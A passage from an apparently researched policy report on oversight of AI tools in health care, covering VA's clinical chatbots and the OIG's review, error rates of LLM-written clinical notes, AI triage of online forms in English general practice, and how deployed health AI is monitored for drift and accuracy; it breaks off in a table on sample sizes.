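VA also had rules for the chatbots before OIG's review. Charles Worthington, who led VA's AI work at the time, told Congress that AI systems, like any other system, must receive an authority to operate before VA puts veterans' data into them (GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*). He described that approval as covering security and privacy, so a chatbot could receive it and still summarize a veteran's record incorrectly.

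OIG responded to the leaders by citing the same memorandum, which requires agencies to manage AI risks in a way that is "proportionate to the anticipated risks from its use." VA had anticipated the risks in a July 2023 bulletin on generative AI, which warned that the technology could significantly harm veterans' privacy and safety and recommended clear guidance and guardrails.

Leaving risk management to individual clinicians also limits which errors can be found. A careful doctor can find a mistake in one note, but discovering that a certain prompt drops allergies from one note in 50 requires comparing many notes from many clinicians. Only someone with access to all those notes can do this, and VA had not assigned anyone to do it.

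Guidance from outside VA also supports this. VA OIG cites the 2025 SAFER guides from the federal health department's office for health information technology, which call for real-world testing and monitoring with local data when an organization uses generative AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VHA's medical facilities, published advice with the Coalition for Health AI. The core elements it lists include three that VHA lacked for its chatbots: formal governance, ongoing quality monitoring and a confidential way for staff to report AI-related safety events voluntarily.

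### The study behind the error rates

OIG had no error rates for VA's chatbots, so it quoted error rates from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Asgari and colleagues gave a model transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor and had it write the clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the procedure each time.

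Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. They marked an error as major if it could affect the patient's care.

| | Number | Rate | Average per note |
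|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 0.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.8 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.64 |

The percentages sound small because they are rates per sentence. A typical note had about 29 sentences, and a typical transcript had about 110. Together, the two kinds of major error add up to about four for every five notes.

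OIG also describes the omission rate as a share of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, but Asgari and colleagues divided by every sentence in the transcripts, which would include greetings and small talk. The notes must therefore have left out more than 3.5 percent of the relevant information.

Asgari and colleagues stress that 44 percent of hallucinations were major, compared with 17 percent of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Hallucinations were still alarming because about 30 percent contradicted a clinically relevant fact, and major ones appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that other staff act on.

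The prompt made an enormous difference. These four experiments all used the same model to write 25 notes.

| Procedure | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Same structure, more specific instructions | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model lists the facts, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Model fills in set fields, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

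Asking the model to list the facts first produced by far the worst results in the table. The first prompt told the model that every decision was a matter of life and death and had to be completely accurate. The second, which did better on every measure, replaced that warning with concrete instructions, such as to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to include symptoms the patient had denied. A gap between 72 major errors and two is very unlikely to be luck, though a difference between four hallucinations and one could be.

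A busy clinician could not have predicted these results. Finding each one required a trial with 25 notes and two reviewers, and VA had run no such trial of the prompts its staff were sharing.

The results also suggest that good prompts may protect patients as much as careful reading does. At the study's average of 0.8 major errors per note, a doctor who caught nine in ten would miss about eight in every 100 notes. With the best procedure in the table, the model made two major errors in 25 notes, or eight per 100, so the same number would remain even if the doctor caught none.

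### How far the study applies to VA

The study also includes findings more encouraging for the leaders, which OIG didn't mention. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes had an average of one error and four omissions. In one of their own experiments, notes written by doctors had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. By these measures, an average chatbot note is about as reliable as a doctor's. Nobody has published the comparison most relevant to patients, which is between chatbot notes and the notes VA clinicians would otherwise write, often in a hurry.

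Everyone on the research team worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes, and some of the prompts came from that product. This gave them a reason to want low error rates. They also kept revising the prompts based on earlier results, so the best procedures might do worse on new consultations.

Asgari and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, and VA's chatbots probably run newer models that make fewer mistakes. But the study used short, tidy conversations with people playing patients. Many veterans have several illnesses and long records. Summarizing years of notes, which the study didn't test, gives a chatbot many more chances to leave something out.

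*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a much wider range of reported hallucination rates, from 1.47 percent to 61.6 percent. The figure OIG quoted is at the very bottom of that range. The checklist also describes Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies, in which only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it and only one analyzed the risks to patients.

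Comparisons with human writers have had mixed results. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that in a study by Van Veen and colleagues, model-written summaries were as good as medical experts' in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. But in an older study of the notes emergency doctors write when they hand off a patient, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers gave the model's notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and the doctors' notes 4.50.

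Purpose-built scribes make mistakes too. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-writing and found some improvement in measures related to burnout. Both scribes still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The high-impact label obliges VA to look for a tool's mistakes, but it doesn't make the tool accurate.

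The study is good evidence for OIG's point that prompts affect safety, but it is poor evidence of how often VA's chatbots are wrong. VA could measure that with the same method, probably at modest cost. Asgari and colleagues paid reviewers £5 a note. At that rate, having two doctors check 25 notes for each of the 56 shared note-writing prompts would cost £14,000. VA would have to pay its doctors more and have senior staff resolve disagreements, but even 20 times that amount would be a small expense for a department of its size.

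Testing every prompt that clinicians might invent would be impractical, as the leaders said. VA could test a few good prompts, recommend them and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It would still need a rule for clinicians who prefer their own prompts.

### The plan for April 2027

OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA. In a May 2026 reply, the under secretary, John Bartrum, agreed with the second and third and agreed "in principle" with the first.

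| OIG's recommendation | VHA's reply | VHA's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use, define which clinical uses are allowed, and set out oversight and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle | Write requirements for clinical use, with controls to enforce them and penalties for misuse |
| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for the chatbots | Agreed | Write guidance on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training |
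| Add AI risks to patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Update the incident system and develop teaching materials |

The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the early warning. The plan includes no limits on clinical use in the meantime.

VHA's guidance would require performance tests before a chatbot goes into clinical use, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring, which are all among the minimum practices for high-impact AI. But VHA did not promise to label the chatbots high-impact. If the safeguards rest only on internal guidance, VHA can relax them by rewriting it, whereas a high-impact label would commit VA to stop using a tool that didn't meet the federal requirements.

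The penalties for misuse could discourage clinicians from mentioning that they used a chatbot when something goes wrong, just as VHA is trying to get such incidents reported. VHA could reduce this risk by keeping safety reports separate from discipline and by making the permitted uses clear before it penalizes anyone.

Soon after the January warning, VA's AI leaders gave the National Center for Patient Safety a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI in VHA. The center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category in an upcoming update of the incident system. It also planned to teach staff to recognize and report AI-related events, and to look for AI when investigating the causes of an incident. By May, the center had written safety information for AI launches, and VA had added it to its support materials for upcoming products.

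These steps deal mainly with reporting and don't measure the chatbots' errors or identify the notes that clinicians have already written with them. Reports of AI-related harm should rise from zero once staff can record it under the new category. VA will have trouble telling whether the increase comes from better reporting or worse software unless it also knows how much clinicians use the chatbots.

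VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open in June 2026. Two of the officials most closely connected with the matter have left or announced their departure. Worthington announced his in March, before OIG published the report, and Bartrum resigned effective 6 July, according to Bureaucracy Times. VHA is also reorganizing its management. The plan can survive these changes because it assigns the work to committees rather than named people, but the new leaders will have to decide how much priority to give a deadline their predecessors set.

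VA has moved faster with the scribe, which it began piloting at ten medical centers in October 2025. ExecutiveBiz reports plans to extend the pilot to more than 130. In September 2026, Abridge won a place on a VA contract worth up to about $776 million to supply scribe software across the health service (Pennic 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*).

The expansion could reduce the risk from the chatbots without new guidance, because clinicians with a scribe have less reason to paste transcripts into VA GPT. It would help less with summaries of old records, which don't begin with a conversation for the scribe to record, so VHA's guidance will matter most for those summaries.

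## Online triage in English general practice

Patients in England fill in online forms themselves, whereas VA's clinicians choose what to paste into a chatbot. General practices use the forms to decide who needs to be seen and how soon. They received 9.5 million in July 2026, of which 6.1 million were clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026). Software that sorts the forms by urgency is spreading, but staff still make most of the decisions. In the best-documented case of harm, staff triaged the patient from a form that left out their history of cancer.

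### From the form to the appointment

A patient fills in a form on the practice's website or in the National Health Service (NHS) App. Some forms have a box for the patient's own words, while others have set questions about a symptom. The form joins a queue at the practice. A receptionist or clinician reads it and chooses the next step, which might be an appointment that day, a routine appointment, a phone call or a trip to a pharmacy. Staff who read a form hours later have only what the patient wrote, whereas a receptionist who hears something worrying on the phone can ask another question straight away.

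Products differ in how much of the triage the software does. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI triage" only for systems that suggest how urgent a request is or where it should go, and notes that some online forms contain no AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assisted triage, in which a person decides, from fully automated triage, in which software routes the request with minimal human oversight.

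| Type of tool | What the software does | Who sets the urgency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online form | Collects the patient's answers | Practice staff | Patchs without its AI add-on |
| Form with urgency flags | Marks requests that may be urgent and advises the patient | Practice staff, who see the flags | Patchs AI Triage |
| Adaptive questions | Chooses follow-up questions and summarizes the answers | A clinician, in most descriptions | My NHS GP, in the NHS App |
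| Autonomous triage | Sets the urgency, picks a service and can book the appointment | The software | GP Triage, Rapid Health's Smart Triage |

Plain online forms are now almost universal. In July 2026, 5,999 of the 6,116 practices in the official figures received at least one submission. Alamoudi and colleagues put the monthly total at about 2.7 million submissions in October 2023. The total has risen since, though part of the rise may reflect suppliers that have since started sending in data.

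The official figures don't show how many forms AI sorted. NHS England's (2025) market survey drew on a list of 54 AI tools from 46 suppliers, but a tool on sale to practices isn't necessarily in use. About 1,000 practices were using Patchs by 2024, but its AI Triage is an optional extra.

### What the 2024 investigation could see

The fullest account of the risks is *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (July 2024), by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England. Its investigators held four focus groups with 35 patients and spoke to staff from 16 practices or local networks, seven regional health boards and five software developers.

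Investigators searched the national database of serious incidents. General practice accounted for 469 of the 50,870 reports from 2021 to 2023, less than 1 percent, although most patient contacts with the NHS happen there. Only 18 of the 469 involved remote care. Investigators also found seven reports in which coroners raised concerns about remote care after deaths between 2018 and 2023.

These numbers cover all remote care, including phone and video consultations, so they don't show how many people were harmed by online forms. A coroner can also raise a concern about remote care without finding that it caused the death.

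Staff at the practices described other cases in which an online tool had contributed to harm through missed or delayed care, and acknowledged that they didn't always report them. HSSIB heard several possible explanations for the small number of reports. Staff may not recognize or report incidents, some practices had only just started using the tools, and GPs may prevent harm by being cautious. The last explanation would be reassuring, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Similarly, VHA's search for AI incidents found none, but that wasn't evidence that its chatbots were safe.

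HSSIB's evidence helps identify how online forms can fail, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do. HSSIB senior investigator Nick Woodier accepted in *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024) that evidence of harm "may currently be limited", but wanted the NHS to address the risks as use of the tools increased.

### What a form leaves out

Free text lets patients describe what matters to them, but they may not know which details a clinician needs. Set questions ask for those details but can restrict the patient to one symptom. GPs told HSSIB that this fails to capture the complexity of patients with several connected problems. Some patients also gave inaccurate answers to get the outcome they wanted.

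Adding questions can make forms harder to use. In research by NHS England, the body that runs the health service, the number of questions was the most important influence on patients' satisfaction, and long forms were hardest for people with weaker reading or digital skills. But staff wanted templates with specific questions for certain symptoms. HSSIB found little research on which design is safest. Some GPs responded by speaking to or seeing every patient who sent a form, which protects patients but takes up time the form was meant to save.

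Other failures occurred outside the online form itself. Where the software didn't connect to the patient record, staff copied requests by hand, sometimes into the wrong patient's notes. Some patients wrongly believed they could no longer phone or visit their practice, and went without care.

Several practices also closed the form early or capped the number of requests per day. Investigators watched a father who had just come home from night work try to get an urgent appointment for his son at 9:30 a.m. The form had already closed and no appointments were left, so the receptionist told him to call 111, the national advice line.

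Practices said they capped online requests for safety, because an unread form might describe an emergency. But a patient who finds the form closed leaves no request for anyone to check. Since 1 October 2025, practices have had to keep their forms open throughout core hours, according to Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025). *50,000 requests in 10 weeks*, a blog post by the supplier Anima, adds that from April 2026 practices may not cap requests and must see clinically urgent patients the same day.

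These rules give more patients access but also increase the number of forms waiting for someone to read them. July's total averages about 44 clinical forms per practice per working day. The trade magazine Pulse reported GP leaders' warnings that staff spend so much time on the forms that practices can offer fewer face-to-face appointments. This workload is the strongest safety argument for software that sorts forms by urgency, since the software can process every form as soon as the patient sends it.

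### A delayed skin cancer diagnosis

In HSSIB's main example, a patient worried that a skin problem was cancer went to the practice in person. Staff told the patient to fill in the online form, and the patient mentioned a history of skin cancer on it. Administrative staff triaged the form the next day, and a GP phoned the patient and made a non-urgent referral to dermatology, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected at that point.

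The skin problem got worse while the patient waited. The patient sent a second form describing signs of a more aggressive cancer but didn't repeat the history. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. At an appointment two weeks later, a GP suspected the more aggressive cancer and made an urgent referral. The patient needed complex surgery, and HSSIB thinks the delay may have contributed to that.

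HSSIB didn't investigate the case itself, but it spoke to the local investigator, whose account suggests several separate failures.

| What went wrong | Where the failure arose |
|---|---|
| The second form didn't bring out the history of skin cancer | Design of the form |
| The tool didn't do enough to show staff earlier contacts and medical history | Links between software systems |
| Staff treated an existing referral as a reason not to hurry | Practice procedure |
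| The practice was short of staff and used the form to manage its workload | Staffing |

The missing history probably mattered less than the assumption about follow-up. The second form already described worrying changes, and staff seem to have known about the referral. A better question about past illness might have helped, but so would a rule that a clinician must read any message from a patient who gets worse while waiting for a specialist.

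AI triage might have recognized the warning signs, but a tool that relies on the patient's words would have lacked the history too. The University of Oxford says this gap is general because triage systems rely almost entirely on the symptoms patients report and don't use their medical records. An Oxford team has £709,630 to work with the supplier Visiba on testing a system meant to address the gap.

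### How a safety case works

England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use it, including general practices. Unlike the US federal safeguards, they apply whether or not an official has decided that a tool is high-impact.

The maker appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the safety work. The maker's team then writes a hazard log of what could go wrong. Each entry describes a hazard, its possible causes, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how the maker will reduce the risk. For example, a patient filling in an online form might omit an important part of their history, and staff might then underestimate the urgency. The maker could add a question about past illness or display the patient's earlier requests, then estimate the remaining risk.

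The clinical safety case report combines this work into an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Before authorizing the release of a product submitted for its approval, NHS England reviews the report, the hazard log and the risk management plan, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*.

A practice then has to assess the risks of using the product locally. These depend largely on who reads the forms and how quickly, which the maker can't control. In the skin cancer case, a maker could have foreseen that staff might wrongly assume a patient was under follow-up, but only the practice could have made sure that a clinician checked. HSSIB found that practices didn't always have the digital safety skills or the time for this work.

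A safety case also depends on the accuracy of its risk estimates. If the maker rates a hazard as unlikely and practices don't report it when it happens, nobody has a reason to revise the rating.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests by telling developers that the work is "legally required". Parliament has strengthened the law so that health bodies must comply with information standards from July 2025 and the duty can cover IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

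NHS England launched its review of the digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 in December 2024. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) listed the risks of AI among the reasons. The review held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025, all of which wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also wanted better coverage of AI, stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organizations that don't comply. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The review had not changed any requirements in either standard by the time the consultation closed.

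### NHS England's reply to HSSIB

HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools and act on the results. In its reply, included in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England agreed that an evaluation could be important but said it had no funding for one. It promised to explore other ways of getting one done by autumn 2025. By then it also planned to have a better process for reviewing products already in use, with new safety standards to follow by autumn 2026. The 2026 date looked hard to meet once the consultation had run into September, because NHS England still had to analyze the responses and publish its proposals.

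NHS England also reported that it had re-examined the approval of one online consultation tool and found the process robust by current procedures. This is weak reassurance because the review covered a single product and tested whether officials had followed the approval process, while many of HSSIB's concerns were about what happened after a practice started using a tool.

The reply warned that the government's decision to abolish NHS England and merge its work into the health department might affect these plans.

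Shaw and colleagues are carrying out a nine-month evaluation of AI triage for the health department, due to finish at the end of January 2027. They plan to interview patients and staff, study the products on the market and propose a way to monitor them. The evaluation should fill part of the gap, but it probably won't produce a rate of missed emergencies because it focuses on AI and how services use it.

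### Testing software that sets the urgency

*AI triage in general practice* (ISRCTN, 2024) is the registry entry for a randomised trial of Patchs AI Triage. The software reads what patients write, flags possible urgent and emergency cases to staff, and tells patients what to do next, such as going to an emergency department. The researchers planned to give it to at least 20 practices immediately and have at least 20 others wait a year. They aimed to collect at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests and compare the share that each group completed late.

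The trial is a far better test than a count of phone calls, but it has two important weaknesses. Practices in the waiting group could ask for AI Triage anyway, which would make the groups more alike. Practice staff also decide which requests count as urgent, so the main result leaves out any form they wrongly mark as routine, as they did with the second form in the skin cancer case. The trial can therefore show whether the software speeds up care for patients whom staff recognize as urgent, but it reveals less about patients whose urgency everyone misses. The registry gives a completion date of April 2026 and lists no results.

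There is little other evidence from general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues looked at the 22 studies in a recent review of AI triage. Nineteen used data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the three in primary care used invented cases or interviews. None tested AI triage on real patients' data from routine general practice. Shaw and colleagues report that the accuracy of digital symptom checkers has ranged from about 48 to 90 percent, too wide a range to support a general claim about their safety.

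Suppliers and officials have mostly published figures on access. Management in Practice reported that an evaluation of Rapid Health's tool at Groves Medical Centre found 47 percent fewer phone calls at peak hours, and that GPs there moved from 10-minute to 15-minute appointments. These changes help patients who struggle to get through, but they don't show whether the software prioritised each patient correctly.

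More than a million patients can already use Rapid Health's Smart Triage in the NHS App to book GP appointments at any hour, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. This is a small share of the roughly 63 million patients registered with practices, according to official figures. The maker of another product, *GP Triage* (2026), advertises that the product removes the need for clinicians to triage every request by hand. Shaw and colleagues found that fully automated systems were not yet widespread in the NHS.

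The government plans a much larger rollout of its own tool, My NHS GP. It should reach more than 200,000 patients by mid-2027 and every user of the NHS App by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. As evidence, officials cite a trial at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29 percent.

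Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had just moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. If patients only switched to the app, the phone queue would shrink but staff would still have as many requests to handle.

Published descriptions also differ on how much human review patients will get. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a clinician reviewing each summary before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England's announcement describes a tool that either directs patients to a service or passes their information to clinicians. The difference matters most for patients the tool directs to a pharmacy or self-care, because if no clinician reads their answers, a wrong decision could go unnoticed until they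 get worse. NHS England has promised that patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways.

### Medical device rules

Software may well count as a medical device if it assesses how urgent a patient's problem is, but may not if it only passes the patient's answers to a practice. HSSIB heard that the boundary was unclear, and warned that a product outside the device rules may get less scrutiny. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces those rules.

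Patchs AI Triage is registered as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, in which makers generally declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements. Registration is therefore little independent evidence that the tool's urgency flags are accurate, and practices have to rely more on the maker's safety case and their own checks. Class I is surprisingly low for software that may tell a patient whether to go to an emergency department, though staff also see the request.

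Shaw and colleagues note that health care organizations are generally legally responsible for clinical decisions, and that it's unclear how they would share that responsibility with developers if software made the decision alone. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal claims, warned in June 2026 that doctors and the NHS could be sued for mistakes made by AI tools, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

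The MHRA has since published findings from a national commission on regulating AI in health care. HTN reports that 73 percent of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61 percent thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Sixty-five percent wanted more surveillance of products after they reach the market.

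## What ongoing monitoring has to measure

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found plans for post-launch checks for only 9 percent of the health AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They describe existing checks as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find errors in most of the systems that VA and English practices use. A veteran whom REACH VET misses has no flag to question, and a survivor can't easily tell that a letter lacks something the law requires. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough for generative AI either. Someone has to check for errors on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. Federal rules require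 continued testing of high-impact tools but let agencies set the schedule.

### Six layers of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care and built around three aims. Integrity checks show whether the software is running and whether a change elsewhere in the hospital's IT has broken something. Performance checks show whether its output stays accurate as medical practice changes, and impact checks show whether patients and clinicians still benefit. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measure changes, and what action to take.

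VBA's burial software shows why a plan needs the last two items. Monthly checks found the faulty letters, but VBA kept sending them for more than two years.

The table adapts this approach to risk flags, claims tools and online triage. Its intervals and triggers are only examples.

| Layer | What to measure | How often | Who checks | What should stop or change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing records, empty fields, sudden changes in averages | Every run | IT staff and a data analyst | A key field is empty: hold the list or send claims to staff |
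| Accuracy and calibration | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, predicted against actual risk; for claims, errors found in the full file | Quarterly and after every update | Analysts or reviewers outside the program | Accuracy falls below a floor set before launch: correct, retrain or suspend |
| Subgroups | The same measures by sex, race, age, site or claim type | Yearly, or more often for large groups | Analyst and clinical or claims lead | One group's results fall below the floor: change the model, rule or threshold |
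| Staff action | Time to contact, people reached, output accepted or overruled | Weekly at first, then monthly | Local managers | Staff ignore most flags or miss planted errors: retrain staff or shorten the list |
| Outcomes | Deaths, attempts, admissions, wrong payments, successful appeals | Yearly | Independent evaluators | A planned study finds harm or no worthwhile benefit: redesign or end the program |
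| Incidents | Harm and near misses | As they arrive, with a monthly review | Patient safety or quality staff | A serious fault could repeat: switch off that function the same day |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends a similar mix of weekly or monthly reviews and extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), advises setting the frequency by risk. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while periodic checks are enough for tools that help with administration or documentation. A chatbot that summarizes patients' histories could count as a documentation tool, but it needs more frequent checks because the next doctor may base treatment on the summary.

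The Joint Commission and CHAI give no numerical thresholds, so each organization has to choose its own. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review about diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting thresholds in advance and trying small corrections before full retraining. Managers who set thresholds after seeing the results can usually find a reason to treat a bad quarter as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds two stronger responses, restricting a tool's use and withdrawing it.

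An agency also needs to be able to stop the software quickly. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), one of the SAFER guides from the federal office for health information technology, recommends that anyone in the IT department have the authority and written instructions to switch off an AI system at any hour. Staff need a plan for working without the system, too. For ADS, that would mean having enough people to gather evidence by hand, which gets harder as VBA relies more on ADS.

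### Bad inputs and drift

Input checks take little effort, and they can catch faults that clinicians would never see. When Meerwijk and colleagues retrained the REACH VET model, four predictors were zero for every patient in the March 2021 data. One counted days of inpatient mental health care over seven months, and the others recorded mental health discharges in the past one, six and 12 months. The study covered almost seven million patients a month, so the zeros can't have been right. The researchers dropped the four predictors from their models.

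The fault may have affected only the researchers' copy of the data. If it had reached the live model, VHA would still have received a list of the normal length, because the program always flags the top 0.1 percent. Veterans recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals would presumably have scored lower, and others would have taken their places on the list. An automated check that compared each predictor's average with the previous month's would have caught the problem before anyone saw the list.

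Drift is harder to spot because every field can look normal. Sometimes the patients change, as when a health service starts treating more older people. The same facts can also come to mean something different. For example, the meaning of an opioid prescription may have changed once VHA prescribed fewer opioids. New diagnostic codes or record systems can also change the data while patients' health stays the same.

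Drift can be sudden. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early in the pandemic, the model's alerts rose by 43 percent and staff temporarily switched it off.

Davis and colleagues studied slower drift in 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They built three models from 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. A drift detector tested whether calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates, was getting worse. When it raised an alarm, a second procedure chose the smallest adequate correction. The team ran these research models on old records, so no surgeon relied on them.

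| Model | Corrections in ten years | Calibration after correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Stable | Not restored |
| Readmission | 6 | Restored | Restored, but sensitivity fell below its starting level |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Stable | Not restored |

A change in the readmission rate shows how calibration can fail. The rate fell from 9.3 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. If a model had gone on predicting 9.3 percent on average, it would have overstated the risk by more than a quarter. The simplest remedy is to adjust the scores without changing the weights:

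corrected risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

Here, s is the model's original weighted sum, a raises or lowers every patient's risk, and b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Before any correction, a is 0 and b is 1.

As long as b is positive, this kind of correction keeps patients in the same order, so the same people stay in REACH VET's top 0.1 percent. VHA would need new weights or new predictors to change who gets flagged. For STORM, VHA selected patients in the trial by a fixed level of predicted risk. If STORM's scores drifted upward, teams would have more patients to review even if nobody was in greater danger. VHA should therefore watch calibration most closely for STORM and the quality of the ranking most closely for REACH VET.

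New weights don't always help much either. Meerwijk and colleagues retrained the REACH VET model for veterans with legal involvement, keeping the number of flags at about 672 a month to avoid adding to clinicians' work. Of about 176 attempts or deaths a month, the retrained model identified four or five more than the model fitted to all patients. They write in their abstract that retraining improves prediction for this group, but the difference was not statistically significant. VHA could test retraining more fairly by fitting the model to one month's data and evaluating it on another's.

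### Groups that drift apart

A model can stay accurate overall while getting worse for a small group. Women had only 9 percent of the operations that Davis and colleagues studied after 2013, so even a large decline in accuracy for women would barely change overall accuracy. From the start, sensitivity for women was 14 percentage points lower than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model.

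The gaps then changed over time, and correcting the models had mixed effects. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Correction improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. Correcting the readmission model returned the accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size.

The gap between groups can be misleading on its own. In the uncorrected pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, which narrowed the gap. A manager watching only the gap would have seen an improvement. Correction helped men more than women and left a wider gap in later years, although calibration was better. VHA should look at each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

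Small numbers limit how often anyone can do this. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race because the other groups were too small to divide into quarters. Data agreements also barred Meerwijk and colleagues from publishing counts below ten. Fewer than ten veterans with legal involvement died by suicide each month, so the paper omits the exact number. Pooling several years of data makes estimates more reliable and easier to publish, but delays the discovery of new problems. VHA could let its own reviewers see the small monthly counts and publish the pooled figures.

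### When a flag prevents what it predicts

Monitoring compares predictions with what happened later, but staff act on the predictions in the meantime. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would attempt suicide without help. Another 200 attempts would happen among patients it doesn't flag. Outreach then prevents 80 of the attempts in the flagged group. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without outreach | With outreach |
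|---|---|---|
| Attempts among flagged patients | 200 | 120 |
| Attempts among other patients | 200 | 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 37.5% |

The model made the same predictions in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because staff prevented 80 attempts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) is about this distortion.

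A model retrained on the second column would learn how often people with these records attempt suicide when they get help, which is less often than they would without it. It might then stop flagging some of them, and they would lose the outreach that had been protecting them.

The developers of REACH VET 2.0 used records from 2016 to 2019. The original program began nationally in 2017, so most of those records probably include some effect of its outreach. Meerwijk and colleagues expect the distortion in their own 2021 data to be small, because the program's measured effects were modest. The distortion would grow if VHA made the program more effective.

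Outreach can also make the model look better than it is, because staff may record more of the attempts that flagged veterans make. VHA can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

Evaluators can run a new model for a few months before staff see its output, to measure its accuracy before any outreach it prompts can affect outcomes. After launch, they can compare patients just above and just below the threshold, or introduce changes at different sites at random times, as VHA did with STORM. They could also withhold flags for a random group of patients, but that would be hard to justify for suicide risk unless there were serious doubt about whether the outreach helped. At a minimum, VHA should record which patients received outreach and when, so that analysts can account for it.

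### How many decisions to check

Reviewers of claims software usually take a sample of decisions and compare each with the full file. Suppose 2 percent of decisions are wrong, scattered at random. A randomly chosen decision then has a 0.98 chance of being right, so the chance that a check of n decisions finds no errors is 0.98ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate still plausible, with 95 percent confidence, after a check that finds no errors.

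| Decisions checked | Chance of missing every error | Highest plausible error rate if the check finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 63% |
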